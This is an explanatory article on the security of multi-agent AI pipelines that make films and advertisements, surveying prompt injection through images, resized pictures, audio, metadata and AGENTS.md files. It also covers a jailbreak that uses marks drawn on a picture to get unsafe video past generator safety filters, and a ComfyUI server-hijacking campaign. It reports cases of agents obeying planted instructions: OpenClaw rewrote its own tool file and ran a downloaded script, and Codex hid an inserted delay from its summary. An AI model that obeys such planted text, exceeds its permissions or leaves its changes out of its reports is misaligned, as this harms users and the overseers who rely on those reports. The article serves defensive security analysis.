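# Security of multi-agent content production pipelines

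## How teams of AI agents make media, and what can be attacked

A multi-agent content production pipeline is a software system in which several AI agents divide the work of making media such as films, advertisements and news items. One agent plans, another generates pictures or footage, and others edit, review and publish. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses actions toward a goal and uses the results to choose the next action. The agents exchange much of their work by saving files to shared storage, where other agents can read them. The security of the pipeline depends on who can misuse those files, the agents' software tools and the accounts they publish from.

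Companies already run such systems. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that turns an advertiser's product data, photographs and footage into video advertisements. When tested on live traffic in TikTok's advertising system, a version trained further on viewers' clicks raised the click-through rate by 2.72% over the first deployed version.

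### From brief to finished video

A production begins with a brief, which may be a single sentence or a full script with product photographs. In *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sort dozens of video-making systems by the part of the work they do, and divide planning into three levels. The script sets out events, characters and dialogue; the shot list breaks the script into shots and tasks; and camera and staging decisions determine how to film each shot. Changing an event in the script late in production can invalidate several scenes, while changing a camera angle doesn't affect the story.

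The pipeline also needs reference material, including pictures of each character, set or product, voices, music and sound effects. A generating agent uses this material to make the shots. Commonly, it first produces a keyframe, a still image that fixes the look of the shot, and then has a video model animate it into a clip. Some systems instead write a program that draws the animation, or build a 3D scene and render it. Editing agents select and order footage for the cut (the assembled sequence) and add narration and music. Reviewer agents, which inspect other agents' work, can send a shot back at any of these points. At delivery, the pipeline may embed a watermark or attach a signed record of the video's origin, for example one that follows the C2PA industry specification. A publishing agent then uploads the result.

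Maintaining the reference material continues throughout this process. Fan and colleagues point out that planning, shot production and editing all read and update the same records. An agent that replaces a character reference may change several shots, and replacing a take may change the cut and the sound. An outdated record spreads an error to every segment that reuses it. Fan and colleagues treat this as a continuity problem, but a file that an attacker planted would spread the same way.

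An *asset* is any file or record that the pipeline reads or writes, such as an image, clip, sound, script, style guide, project file, model file or piece of metadata. The *asset library* is the shared store that agents take assets from and add them to. A *derived asset* is one that an agent made from other assets, which are called its *ingredients*. For example, a keyframe is an ingredient of a clip, and the clip is an ingredient of the cut.

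### What the agents store and reread

*FRAMEWORKERS* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a video system built around two coordinating agents. The Director decides what to do next. It keeps an ordered list of tasks, called the Task Stack, which it can change only by adding a task or deleting one that has not yet run. The Assistant carries out the chosen task. It fetches the inputs from a shared Workspace, calls the specialist sub-agent that the Director picked, checks the output and writes the result back.

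The Workspace holds text records such as scripts and storyboards, the generated pictures, sound and video, detailed logs, and a "global memory" of summaries. The summaries matter most for planning because the Director works from the Assistant's summaries rather than the raw files. A false summary could therefore mislead the Director even if every stored picture were sound. Before an output enters the Workspace, the Assistant checks that the expected fields are present, that the file exists and that the result fits the task. Each record can also store the asset's provenance, meaning its recorded history. The Assistant's checks catch broken work, but they do not cover whether the source is trustworthy or whether the content carries text aimed at a later agent.

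*Better Call CineCrew* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system modelled on a film crew. An agent called the Art Department builds a library of set images and character sheets, which show each character from several angles with notes on wardrobe and personality. The plan for the film points to these images instead of containing them, using an ID, an address or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Chen and colleagues chose pointers for consistency, but the kind of pointer also affects security. A hash can reveal that someone has altered a file, but only if an agent checks the file against it, while an ID or an address keeps working even after the file has been altered or replaced.

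CineCrew also keeps a Production Rulebook, a shared memory that starts with general filming rules and grows during the job. An agent called the Dailies Reviewer checks each clip for faults that a viewer could notice, such as a face that changes or a prop that vanishes between shots. The system then records accepted keyframes, final prompts and failure tags in the Rulebook. In the published procedure, this happens before the test that decides whether to accept the clip, so the Rulebook also stores information from rejected clips. The system adds selected entries to the instructions of other crew members.

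A designer might avoid the risk by doing without the shared library, but the CineCrew results suggest that characters would then be much less consistent. When Chen and colleagues removed the memory of character sheets and sets, the score for keeping a character's identity across clips fell from 75.12 to 61.29.

*FilmWorld* (Zuo, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) turns short novels into films, ideally with 20 to 50 scenes and 50 to 300 shots. It tracks a "world state" throughout the film: each character's age and costume, the season and weather at each location, and the condition of each prop. The system gives each combination of these details an identifier. When a combination first appears, the system generates a reference image and stores it in a central library, then retrieves that image for every later shot with the same combination.

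FilmWorld computes the identifier from the description (name, age, costume), not the picture, so if someone swapped the picture, the identifier would stay the same and later shots would fetch the substitute. The verifier compares each new keyframe with the written specification and with the same reference image that guided its generation, so a frame that follows a wrong reference may pass unless the error also contradicts the specification. This is an inference from the design. FilmWorld's nine metrics cover cinematic presentation, consistency and fidelity to the novel, and do not measure how the system behaves after someone tampers with the library.

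### How content turns into action

Several of these agents run on a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and responds with text or tool calls. A *tool call* is a structured request that makes software do something, such as write a file or publish a video. In Bu and colleagues' system, a VLM reviews the product data and source footage and writes a structured draft. Software checks the draft's format, and then video generators and rendering tools such as CapCut execute it with no further reasoning step. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *VisualLeakBench* that production VLMs copied words visible in images into their tool calls.

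Some of the input comes from strangers by design. In *AdProducer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an advertising agent a web search, a page browser and an image search. The agent looks up the product, picks reference pictures and writes a storyboard. A video generator then receives the storyboard and pictures. AgenticGen may also retrieve other advertisers' best-performing videos and imitate their narrative pattern.

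*Prompt injection* is text or other content in material an agent reads that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its task. The software around the model puts a fetched page into the model's context, the same input that holds the task, and the model can't reliably tell data from instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes this as confusion between instructions and data, and draws the security boundary around the whole workflow instead of the model alone. *Poisoned asset* is a broader, related term for an asset that someone planted or altered so that agents which later use it go wrong, whether or not it contains instructions. For example, a photo of last year's version of a product can be a poisoned asset even if it contains no text.

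An attacker can inject a prompt without touching the model by controlling a single resource that the agent will fetch, according to *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026). The paper counts this weakness in 102 of 147 recorded runs, but that count is a poor guide to how often injections succeed. The run the paper cites as evidence shows an agent claiming a search that it never carried out, a fabrication that requires no attacker.

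### An example: six agents and one library

An invented example is a pipeline of six agents that makes advertisements for a camera brand. All six can read and write its one asset library, but only the Publisher agent can log in to the brand's channels.

| Agent | Work | What it leaves in the library |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Receives the brief and the supplier's material, looks up the product on the web | Product photo, product sheet |
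| Writer | Writes the script and the shot list | Script, shot list |
| Generator | Calls image and video models | 12 keyframes, 12 clips |
| Editor | Assembles clips, adds music and captions | 3 cuts |
| Reviewer | Compares the work with the brief and the product sheet, then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes | Review notes |
| Publisher | Uploads accepted cuts | Record of what went out, and where |

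A supplier sends one photograph of a new camera. Intake files it and uses it to make a product sheet with the camera's look, name and main features. The sheet feeds 12 keyframes, each keyframe feeds one clip, and the Editor assembles the 12 clips into 3 cuts of different lengths. Including the sheet, 28 assets derive from the one photograph.

Real systems divide the work in a similar way. *Co-Director* (2026), which also makes video advertisements, has an orchestrator, a pre-production agent, separate agents for keyframes, video and audio, and a post-production agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tests attacks on a team of the same size, six agents that analyse financial documents. It describes each agent by its role, the tools it may use and a trust boundary, which lists the other agents that may send it messages.

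That description only partly fits the advertising pipeline, because of the library. Even if the rules forbid Intake to send messages to the Publisher, Intake can still write a product sheet in the library, and the Publisher can open it to fill in a caption. A boundary that covers only messages doesn't prevent this.

### A good video and a secure pipeline

Output quality is the question of whether the piece is good. For AdProducer, Li and colleagues devised a score with five parts:

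quality = 0.4 × product appearance + 0.2 × accuracy of on-screen text + 0.2 × demonstration of the selling point + 0.1 × shot design + 0.1 × aesthetics

Bu and colleagues rely on clicks and on a rubric for clickbait and visible defects. All these measures are based on the finished video or on how viewers respond to it.

Pipeline security concerns the assets, tools and accounts behind the video. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a proposal for controlling how agents use tools, defines the attacker's goal as violating confidentiality, integrity or availability, the usual terms of computer security. In a media pipeline, confidentiality means that only authorised people can see unreleased footage, client documents and passwords. Integrity means that no one has changed an asset, a tool's behaviour or what an account publishes without authorisation. Availability means that agents can reach the library and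 tools when they need them, for instance on the night before a launch.

A pipeline can produce a perfect video even when its security has failed. Suppose the supplier's photograph contains a line of faint text that a person would overlook. Intake's model treats the line as an instruction, opens the folder for another client's unreleased phone and sends the contents to an outside address with its next web request. Each tool does something ordinary, but *ToolGuardian* warns of this combination, in which one tool can reach sensitive local material and another can send data outside. The sheet, keyframes and clips are all correct, the Reviewer accepts the three cuts and the campaign goes well, so even a higher quality score would not have revealed the leak.

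The reverse case, a faulty advertisement without a security breach, is more familiar. The Generator draws the camera with a lens the real product lacks, the Reviewer misses the error, and the Publisher releases the advertisement. Nobody tampered with anything, no secret leaked, and every agent stayed within its permissions. Video models readily make such errors. When Li and colleagues prompted the generator MiniMax H3 directly with short briefs, without AdProducer's research, its advertisements averaged 17.3 out of 100.

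The two questions overlap when an attacker wants the video itself to be wrong. If the supplier puts a false battery life on the product sheet, an accuracy check could catch it, but only if it uses facts from another source. Li and colleagues score their videos against a fact table and official images that their agent never sees. The Reviewer in the six-agent pipeline has the brief and the product sheet, which contains the false number.

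### Attackers and their footholds

Researchers disagree more about whom to trust in an agent system than about who might attack it. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) considers attacks by people who control outside content and by people who write components for agents. It assumes that the agent's users, vendors and model providers are honest. Other researchers also count users and insiders as threats. This wider list seems to fit a media pipeline better, because the pipeline involves suppliers, freelancers and shared folders.

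**A supplier of material** has the easiest way in, because the pipeline routinely accepts and stores the supplier's photographs, specifications and captions. The supplier may also be honest but have lost control of its computers, in which case an attacker's file comes from a familiar sender and nobody has a reason to doubt it.

**The author of a web page** has no relation to the brand. *SoK* (2026), a survey of entry points for attacks on agent systems, describes a "malicious content provider" who hides prompts in a page or poisons a PDF that an agent might read. This attacker need not be a user of the system but has to wait for Intake to find the page. Manipulating search results can make this more likely.

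**The publisher of an add-on** supplies a tool, a plug-in or a whole sub-agent. Such a component can look harmless but hide other behaviour in its code. It can also change after approval. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run on servers, assumes that a hostile tool server can alter its descriptions and answers at any time. Agents choose tools by reading these descriptions. In the FRAMEWORKERS experiments, Li and colleagues added two sub-agents that the Director had not seen in training, each with a text description and the code to run it. The Director correctly selected one in 93.0% of cases and the other in 99.2%. Both additions were benign, and the result suggests that the system is easy to extend, but a publisher could also use a misleading description to influence the Director's choice.

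**A compromised agent** is often the second stage of one of the attacks above. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also includes misconfigured agents and agents acting on a manipulated delegation, and assumes they will exploit their place in the chain to exceed their authority. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* makes the pessimistic assumption that after a successful injection the attacker picks every later tool and argument. Under that assumption, a hijacked Writer still cannot log in to the brand's channels, but it can rewrite the product sheet, replace a clip or leave a note for the Publisher.

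**An insider** starts with legitimate access, which may be broad, like that of an administrator of the library, or very limited. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* singles out users with few privileges who ask an agent to do what they are not allowed to do themselves. For example, a junior editor who cannot open the folder of unreleased products might ask the Editor agent for "a few reference shots of the new model". The agent can open the folder, so unless a rule limits its access to that of the person asking, the pictures end up in the next draft.

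## Instructions hidden in images, sound and documents

A line of faint text in a supplier's photograph can redirect Intake because the model receives its task and the material it fetches in the same input. That input is one sequence of tokens, the small units in which a model processes text. An encoder turns pictures and recordings into tokens, or into lists of numbers that the model handles in much the same way, and these join the sequence. The model computes its output from everything in the sequence.

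Databases once had a similar problem, when text that a visitor typed into a web form could become part of a database command. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Markers show where the user's turn starts and where a fetched file starts, and developers train models to give more weight to the user, but training only makes models more likely to do so. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, trace the problem to 2022 tests of GPT-3 and several older models, which had no reliable way to tell the operator's instructions from other text. All three work for Preamble, a company with a patent on defences against prompt injection.

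The distinction is even harder to make in media work, because a brief is supposed to contain instructions. Agents should comply when a client asks for a 15-second cut, a blue background or a different song, but not when the same document asks for the contents of another client's folder. The two requests may look alike, so an agent would have to work out who wrote each one and what that person is allowed to request. According to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), criminals are already developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents.

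### Text in pictures

Intake, the Generator and the Reviewer all open images. If they run on VLMs, they can read any words in them, such as a printed label, a note at the edge of a set photograph or pale letters on a white wall. An attacker who hijacks them through this text could make Intake leak another client's files, as in the earlier example, make the Generator waste the rendering budget, or make the Reviewer accept a faulty cut.

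In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who controls only an image can make an agent act against its user. Each of 100 tasks paired a document image with an ordinary question about it. The agent also had a tool, which it was instructed to use only if the user's request required it. The attacker could only add one line of text at the top of the image. An attempt counted as a success only if the model issued the tool call the attacker had chosen, with the exact name and arguments, rather than describing the call or promising to make it.

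The attack succeeded in 47% of cases on GPT-5.5, 47% on Claude Opus 4.7, 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 85% to 100% on three open-weight models. In a second test, the agent's instructions contained an invented person's private details and a ban on revealing them. The attacker obtained the targeted detail in at least 90% of cases on the commercial models and at least 82% on the open-weight ones. In a media pipeline, a similar attack could leak the name of an unreleased product from the Writer's instructions into a caption.

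Earlier attacks did much worse under the same conditions, and none of those compared exceeded 18% on a commercial model. Some add fine noise to the image, computed on models whose parameters the attacker can read, while others state the attacker's goal in plain language. In *Repeat-After-Me*, the added line requests a specific piece of output instead of a change of task. The model can produce that output and still answer the user's question, so the two requests conflict less.

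Success also depends heavily on the wording, which the attacker refines by automated search. A second language model proposes 32 versions of the line at a time, tries them on the target and improves the best one, for up to 50 rounds. Without the search and a stock of phrasings that had worked before, the attack succeeded in only 6% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 4% with Opus 4.7.

A supplier who sends one photograph to an unknown pipeline lacks this attacker's ability to query the target model with the user's actual question. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues reused finished lines on other images with other questions, the success rate fell to 30% on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lines they developed on Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

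Making the text hard to notice also weakened the attack on two of the three commercial models. With letters 8 pixels high, success fell to 7% on Opus 4.7 and 5% on GPT-5.5, and when the text had almost no contrast with the page, the attack never worked on either. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the small text in 76% of cases and the faintest text in 77%. A person who glances over incoming photographs would therefore protect a pipeline built on Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 much better than one built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

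These experiments used document images, and a photograph full of objects and textures may give different results. The team also placed every image in the user's turn, as if the user had attached it. An agent that opens a file from an asset library usually receives it as a tool result, and the team expects the attack to work less well there because developers train models to give tool results less weight. The published rates therefore apply better to an image attached to a brief than to one that an agent fetches from the library.

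### An agent that overwrote its own instructions

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on its owner's computer and can receive messages from chat services such as Discord. At each launch, it loads several text files into its system prompt, the part of the input with the highest authority. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried to make a simulated copy of the agent overwrite one of these files with a sentence permitting something its owner had not authorised. The attacker was a stranger in a chat channel, and the agent's instructions contained repeated warnings about messages from outside.

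With text messages alone, the attack never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining a text message with a prepared image raised the success rates to 90% and 100%, respectively. The team then sent one such image and one message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent overwrote TOOLS.md, the file that describes how it should use its tools. After a follow-up message from the attacker, it downloaded and ran a script.

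The attack also relied on the accompanying message, which imitated the structure of a conversation so that what followed seemed to come from the owner. A pipeline that accepts a photograph with a covering note from a supplier gives an attacker the same two channels. It may also hold files like TOOLS.md. CineCrew's Production Rulebook, for example, feeds into other agents' instructions. An attacker who can add one sentence to such a file no longer needs the image.

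### Words that appear after resizing

Pipelines routinely shrink images to make thumbnails, previews and contact sheets, and sometimes to reduce the cost of running a model. An attacker can prepare an image containing text that a model detects only after the image is shrunk. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated scenes with dense textures, such as foliage or woven cloth, that contain letters legible mainly at low resolution. They counted a success when a model reported the hidden text at 64 × 64 pixels but not at 512 × 512.

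On average, four commercial models met this test in 58.75% of cases. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 × 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336 × 336, so the risk is mostly in very small images. An Editor that picks shots from a sheet of thumbnails could be exposed, while a Reviewer that looks at larger frames is much less exposed. The test compares only what models report at two sizes, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that a person would overlook the letters at full size.

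Agents also often notice a hidden instruction without following it. When the team placed the images on web pages, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% in the baseline condition. It took a harmful action in only 4.00%, against 2.33% in the baseline, a difference of about five actions with 300 cases. GPT-4o showed a similar gap between noticing and acting.

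*Chameleon* (2025) reports a much higher success rate, 84.5% across several degrees of shrinking, against 32.1% for images that the attacker doesn't adjust. Its attacker keeps changing the image in response to the target model's answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues fixed their images before querying any of the four models. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker who can practise on the target does better in this channel too.

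### Captions, metadata, scripts and briefs

A media file usually arrives with text that the audience never sees, such as a title, keywords, a description, a copyright notice or notes inside a project file. Intake may read this text when it files the asset, the Editor may search it to find a shot, and the Publisher may copy the description into an upload form. The Publisher is the only agent with access to the brand's channels, and if hijacked by instructions in this text, it could release an unfinished cut or change the link under a video.

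A description hidden in an image file can affect the agent only if the surrounding software passes it to the model along with the pixels. The model then receives the description as ordinary text, which is a better-understood route for attackers than images.

McHugh and colleagues list metadata fields, invisible text in PDFs and altered transcripts of YouTube videos among the channels for hidden instructions, but give no success rates for them. The closest measurements they cite are for web pages and emails. Using the BIPIA benchmark, Yi and colleagues found that every model they tested was vulnerable to instructions planted in such material, and that more capable models followed them more often. Models would probably respond similarly to instructions in metadata that reaches them, though a short keyword field gives an attacker less room than an email.

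The Writer works from scripts and briefs, which have plenty of room for hidden instructions. A long PDF can contain them in white text on a white page or in an appendix paragraph that nobody at the agency reads. Researchers have already hidden text in their academic papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems, and a script could include similar text aimed at the Reviewer. A hijacked Writer could also put the attacker's instructions into the shot list, which the Generator follows. Malicious add-ons can plant text in an agent's input through their descriptions.

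### Speech, music and other sound

The simplest audio attack is a spoken instruction. Someone in a supplied interview addresses the editing software, a transcription tool writes the words into the caption file, and the Editor reads them as text. A person listening to the clip would notice the instruction, at least if they understood the language.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, a harder-to-hear attack on models that process sound directly, without transcribing it first. Its small changes to a recording resemble the echo of a room. The researchers adjusted each recording to work with 100 user requests, then tested it with 100 others. Across 13 models, the average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on what the attacker wanted the model to do. SpeechGPT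 was much more resistant than the other models.

Three of the models could use tools, and the attack made them search the web, download a file or email the user's calendar to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini completed the calendar theft in 59% of trials, a lower rate than the other two, largely because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. An Editor with the same weakness might follow instructions hidden in a music track and search the asset library for unreleased footage, or swap the approved narration for another file.

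Acoustic measurements suggest that music hides the changes particularly well. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared each altered recording with a copy to which they had added ordinary echo, so the measurements indicate how closely the attack resembles natural echo. A sound engineer who has the dry original might still hear a difference. Mixing and compression would alter the recording further and might destroy the effect before the final cut, but Intake and the Editor may process the supplier's file before either step.

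AudioHijack also requires access to the model's parameters, but many audio models are open-weight, and some companies publish models closely related to those in their commercial services. The researchers prepared recordings on their own computers that made voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take actions the user had not authorised.

### When a video generator follows the instructions

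An image-to-video generator also responds to words and marks in a picture. A director can draw an arrow, for example, to show which way a car should move. *VII* (2026), short for Visual Instruction Injection, uses this ability to get around safety filters. The attacker takes a harmless picture and adds neutral-looking text, boxes and arrows that together express a request for a forbidden video. Filters that check the picture and the prompt before generation detect little wrong, and the harmful content appears only in the generated video.

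The attack produced unsafe video in 83.5% of attempts on PixVerse V5, 81.5% on Kling 2.5 Turbo, 53.0% on Veo 3.1 and 51.0% on Seedance 1.5 Pro. Typing the forbidden request directly succeeded in 24.5% to 36.0% of attempts. A video counted as unsafe if any of three classifiers flagged a single sampled frame. This is a strict test, but a separate evaluation by a vision-language model gave similar results. On PixVerse, removing the boxes and arrows reduced the success rate to 32.5%.

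In these experiments, the attacker is the generator's user, who supplies the picture and a prompt telling the generator to follow the picture's instructions. A supplier who sends a marked photograph to an advertising pipeline controls only the picture. The pipeline's prompt might describe a slow pan across a camera, and the generator could follow that instead of the marks. *VII* shows that commercial generators can act on such marks, but its success rates don't apply to this situation.

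Steering a video model also has different consequences from hijacking an agent. The video model has no tools, so it can only produce a bad clip. The clip may be offensive or show a competitor's logo, but the Reviewer can see it. The Generator agent, which writes the prompts and calls the video model, can read the library and make tool calls. One marked photograph might pass through both, and if it hijacks the agent, the damage can happen elsewhere even when the footage is flawless.

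### Filters, image clean-up and training

Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested seven simple defences on images they had prepared against undefended models. The table gives the share of cases in which the attacker still obtained the chosen tool call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Rule: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
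| Rule: use tools only if the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then enlarge | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extract the text with a second model, omitting suspected injections | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about text found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Extract all text and label it as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defense in the table works well on all three models. Blurring nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still succeeded 57% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rule about tool use helped with Gemini but made no real difference to GPT-5.5. A company could therefore lose most of its protection just by changing its model provider.

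Filtered text extraction may have performed poorly because the main model still receives the original image, including the attacker's line. The second model removes suspicious sentences only from the extracted text. A company could discard the image of an invoice and keep the clean text, but a media pipeline can't discard a product photograph because the Generator needs it.

Shrinking an image to clean it up blurs small text but can also bring out words designed to appear at low resolution. Zhao and colleagues tested compression, blurring and three other generic treatments against their resized images, and none made a meaningful difference. The attack succeeded 67% to 69% of the time with these treatments and 68% without them.

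Their own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not at full size. This reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean images. The researchers then gave the attacker access to the detector for one round of adaptation. On a separate set of images, ScaleGuard still reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%, although it caught a smaller share of the attacks. One round is a mild test, and the check reads every image ten times. That much computation may be practical for photographs from suppliers, but less so for every frame of a film.

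The figures in the table are for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Real attackers can change their images until the filter accepts them, and adapting attacks in this way seems to work, at least for text. Chen, Tsai and colleagues cite a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026), in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every combination of model and defence tested. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. If each image had an independent 5% chance of success, a supplier who sent 20 would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

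Training the model to ignore planted instructions is attractive because it would cover every channel at once. McHugh and colleagues report that Yi and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks in the BIPIA benchmark to almost zero by modifying the model itself, without harming its ordinary work. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the methods work when an attacker searches for new attacks.

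In the *Repeat-After-Me* search, successful attacks took a median of 1 round on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 on GPT-5.5 and 17 on Opus 4.7. At 32 attempts per round, 17 rounds is about 540 attempts. An advertising agency would notice that many photographs, but an attacker can test them on a paid account with the same model and send the agency only the one that works. For this reason, some designs separate the agent that reads outside material from the one that acts, so that safety doesn't depend on recognising every hidden instruction.

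## Files that run code or change a model

Separating the agent that reads outside material from the one that acts doesn't help when opening a file is itself an action. Some files in a media pipeline contain programs, which can run without anyone fooling a model. Others contain standing instructions for agents, or numbers that change what an image generator draws. An asset library may store all of these next to ordinary photographs.

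### What opening each file permits

ComfyUI, a free tool for making images and video, is an example of creative software whose files can execute code. Users connect boxes called nodes that each do one job, such as loading a picture or running a model, and save the diagram as a workflow graph. Anyone can publish add-on nodes, and the security company Snyk's *Don't Get Too Comfortable* counted more than 1,300. ComfyUI runs the add-ons in its folder every time it starts, so installing one means running its author's code on the server.

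A workflow graph is a text file that determines which installed nodes run and what input they receive. Some nodes run Python code supplied as input. The same workflow can therefore be harmless on one machine but take over another whose add-ons include such a node.

Scene files from the 3D program Blender can also contain Python scripts, which artists use for tasks such as controlling a character's movements. By default, Blender doesn't run these scripts automatically, but a studio that relies on them may allow it to. Older AI model files often use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can make the computer call functions while it loads the file.

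Files that configure agents instead take effect when the model reads them. AGENTS.md is a common name for a file of project conventions that coding agents load when they start a task. A *skill* is a folder of instructions for one type of job, such as cutting a trailer, and may include scripts for the agent to run. Developers want agents to follow these files, so an agent is more likely to obey a malicious line in one of them than the same line in a photograph.

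An *adapter* is a small file of changes to a generator's parameters. A studio might use one to teach an image model a house style or the shape of a product.

| Asset | What opening it permits | Possible harm in the camera pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on node | Its author's code runs on the server | Unreleased stills go to an outside address |
| Workflow graph | Installed nodes run with input that the file's author chose | A render job takes over the server |
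| 3D project file | Embedded scripts run, if the settings allow it | A script copies stored passwords |
| Model file in pickle format | Code may run during loading | The same, before the model draws anything |
| Instruction file or skill | New instructions enter the agent's input, sometimes with scripts | The Editor puts a false link in every caption |
| Adapter | The generator draws different images | A certain word in the prompt produces a rival's logo |

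### The 2026 campaign against ComfyUI servers

In March 2026, Censys, a company that maps servers on the internet, found attack tools in a directory that their owner had left open. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) reconstructs the campaign from these tools and their logs. The attacker targeted ComfyUI servers for their powerful graphics cards and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. A companion script could also turn the servers into proxies, which relay other people's internet traffic and hide its origin.

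ComfyUI has no built-in login, so operators have to put one in front of it. Censys found more than 1,000 instances exposed to the internet, not counting decoy servers that researchers run to attract attackers.

The attacker's scanner checked addresses on Amazon, Google and Oracle's cloud services. When it found ComfyUI, it requested the list of installed nodes and looked for any that run code. It then submitted a workflow that passed a small program to one of those nodes, and the program downloaded the rest of the malware. The program also produced a blank image so that the workflow would finish without an error that might alert the owner.

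If the server had no suitable node, the scanner looked for ComfyUI-Manager, an add-on that installs other add-ons, and used it to install a suitable node. It could also install the attacker's own package, which ran malicious code during installation. After a successful attack, the scanner deleted the server's job history.

In one cycle, the scanner covered about 6,400 addresses and found 624 live instances. Of these, 359 had ComfyUI-Manager and 80 already had an exploitable node. The scanner confirmed 214 instances as vulnerable and logged 97 successful compromises, most of them through the package installation. An owner who had avoided dangerous nodes could still have the server compromised if strangers could reach ComfyUI-Manager.

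The count of 97 is the attacker's own. When Censys checked the hosts that the log listed as vulnerable, many were open, but some required a login. The scanner may have been wrong about those, or their owners may have secured them later. The attacker also ran into many decoys, so the 624 instances probably include some servers that nobody used for production.

Version 8.2 of the scanner added two ways to reinfect a server. It installed a fake node called "GPU Performance Monitor", which correctly reported the name of the graphics card but downloaded the malware again every six hours. It also replaced ComfyUI's default workflow with a malicious one that ran the attack whenever the program started. Removing the mining software and restarting the server would therefore have reinfected it. By April, the malware could also spread to poorly protected servers on the same local network, which in a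 studio might include those holding the asset library.

The attackers used exposed servers to mine cryptocurrency and run proxies, and did not attack through an AI agent. Censys describes no stolen footage or altered images. A login in front of ComfyUI would have stopped the scanner.

### When agents build and run the workflows

A login gives much less protection if the malicious workflow comes from an agent that has already logged in. *Knowledge-Centric Agents for Workflow Generation in ComfyUI* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) describes an agent that turns a written request into a workflow and runs it. The agent plans a strategy, outlines the graph, fills in the settings and converts the result into a file that ComfyUI can run. It was trained and tested on 912 workflows, chosen from more than 10,000 collected from the internet by removing near-duplicates and graphs that were too simple or too complex.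 A workflow that misuses a node could pass those filters.

In a pipeline like this, a prompt injection can lead to code execution. If text in a supplier's photograph hijacks the Generator, the Generator can write a workflow with a node that runs code and send it to ComfyUI, even if the Generator has no tool for running programs. This lets the supplier run code on a server that can't be reached from the internet.

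Agents that repair their own errors give attackers another way to run code. When a workflow needs a missing add-on, the simplest repair is to install it, and an agent with access to ComfyUI-Manager might do so without checking who published it. A person who builds a workflow by hand at least sees its diagram, but in an automated pipeline perhaps nobody does, and the Reviewer sees only the picture. The Censys attacker returned a blank image, which a Reviewer would reject, but a more careful attacker could return the requested picture.

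An agent may also use a workflow that someone else made. Snyk warns that people share workflows on public galleries and that users rarely check them before importing them. In some software, importing a workflow is enough to cause harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flowise Flaw Gives Attackers Full Server Control* describes a flaw in Flowise, a platform for building agents. When a logged-in user imported a malicious workflow file, the editor ran a command from the file while loading the diagram, before the user had saved or started anything. An agent that imported a supplier's file through such an editor only to inspect it could trigger the same kind of attack.

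### Planting instructions in AGENTS.md

In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* described how a malicious software library could redirect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company's security testers wrote a library and a small program that used it. When the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment, it wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to ignore the user's request, add a five-minute delay to the program and keep the change out of its summaries.

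The developer in the test had asked Codex only to change a greeting. Codex inserted the delay, and the program NVIDIA published still has the old greeting. Codex also added a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the summary of the proposed change didn't mention it. A media pipeline has a similar weakness if the Reviewer relies on the Editor's notes about a cut instead of watching the cut.

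NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI replied that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency (a library the attacker already controls), and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment".

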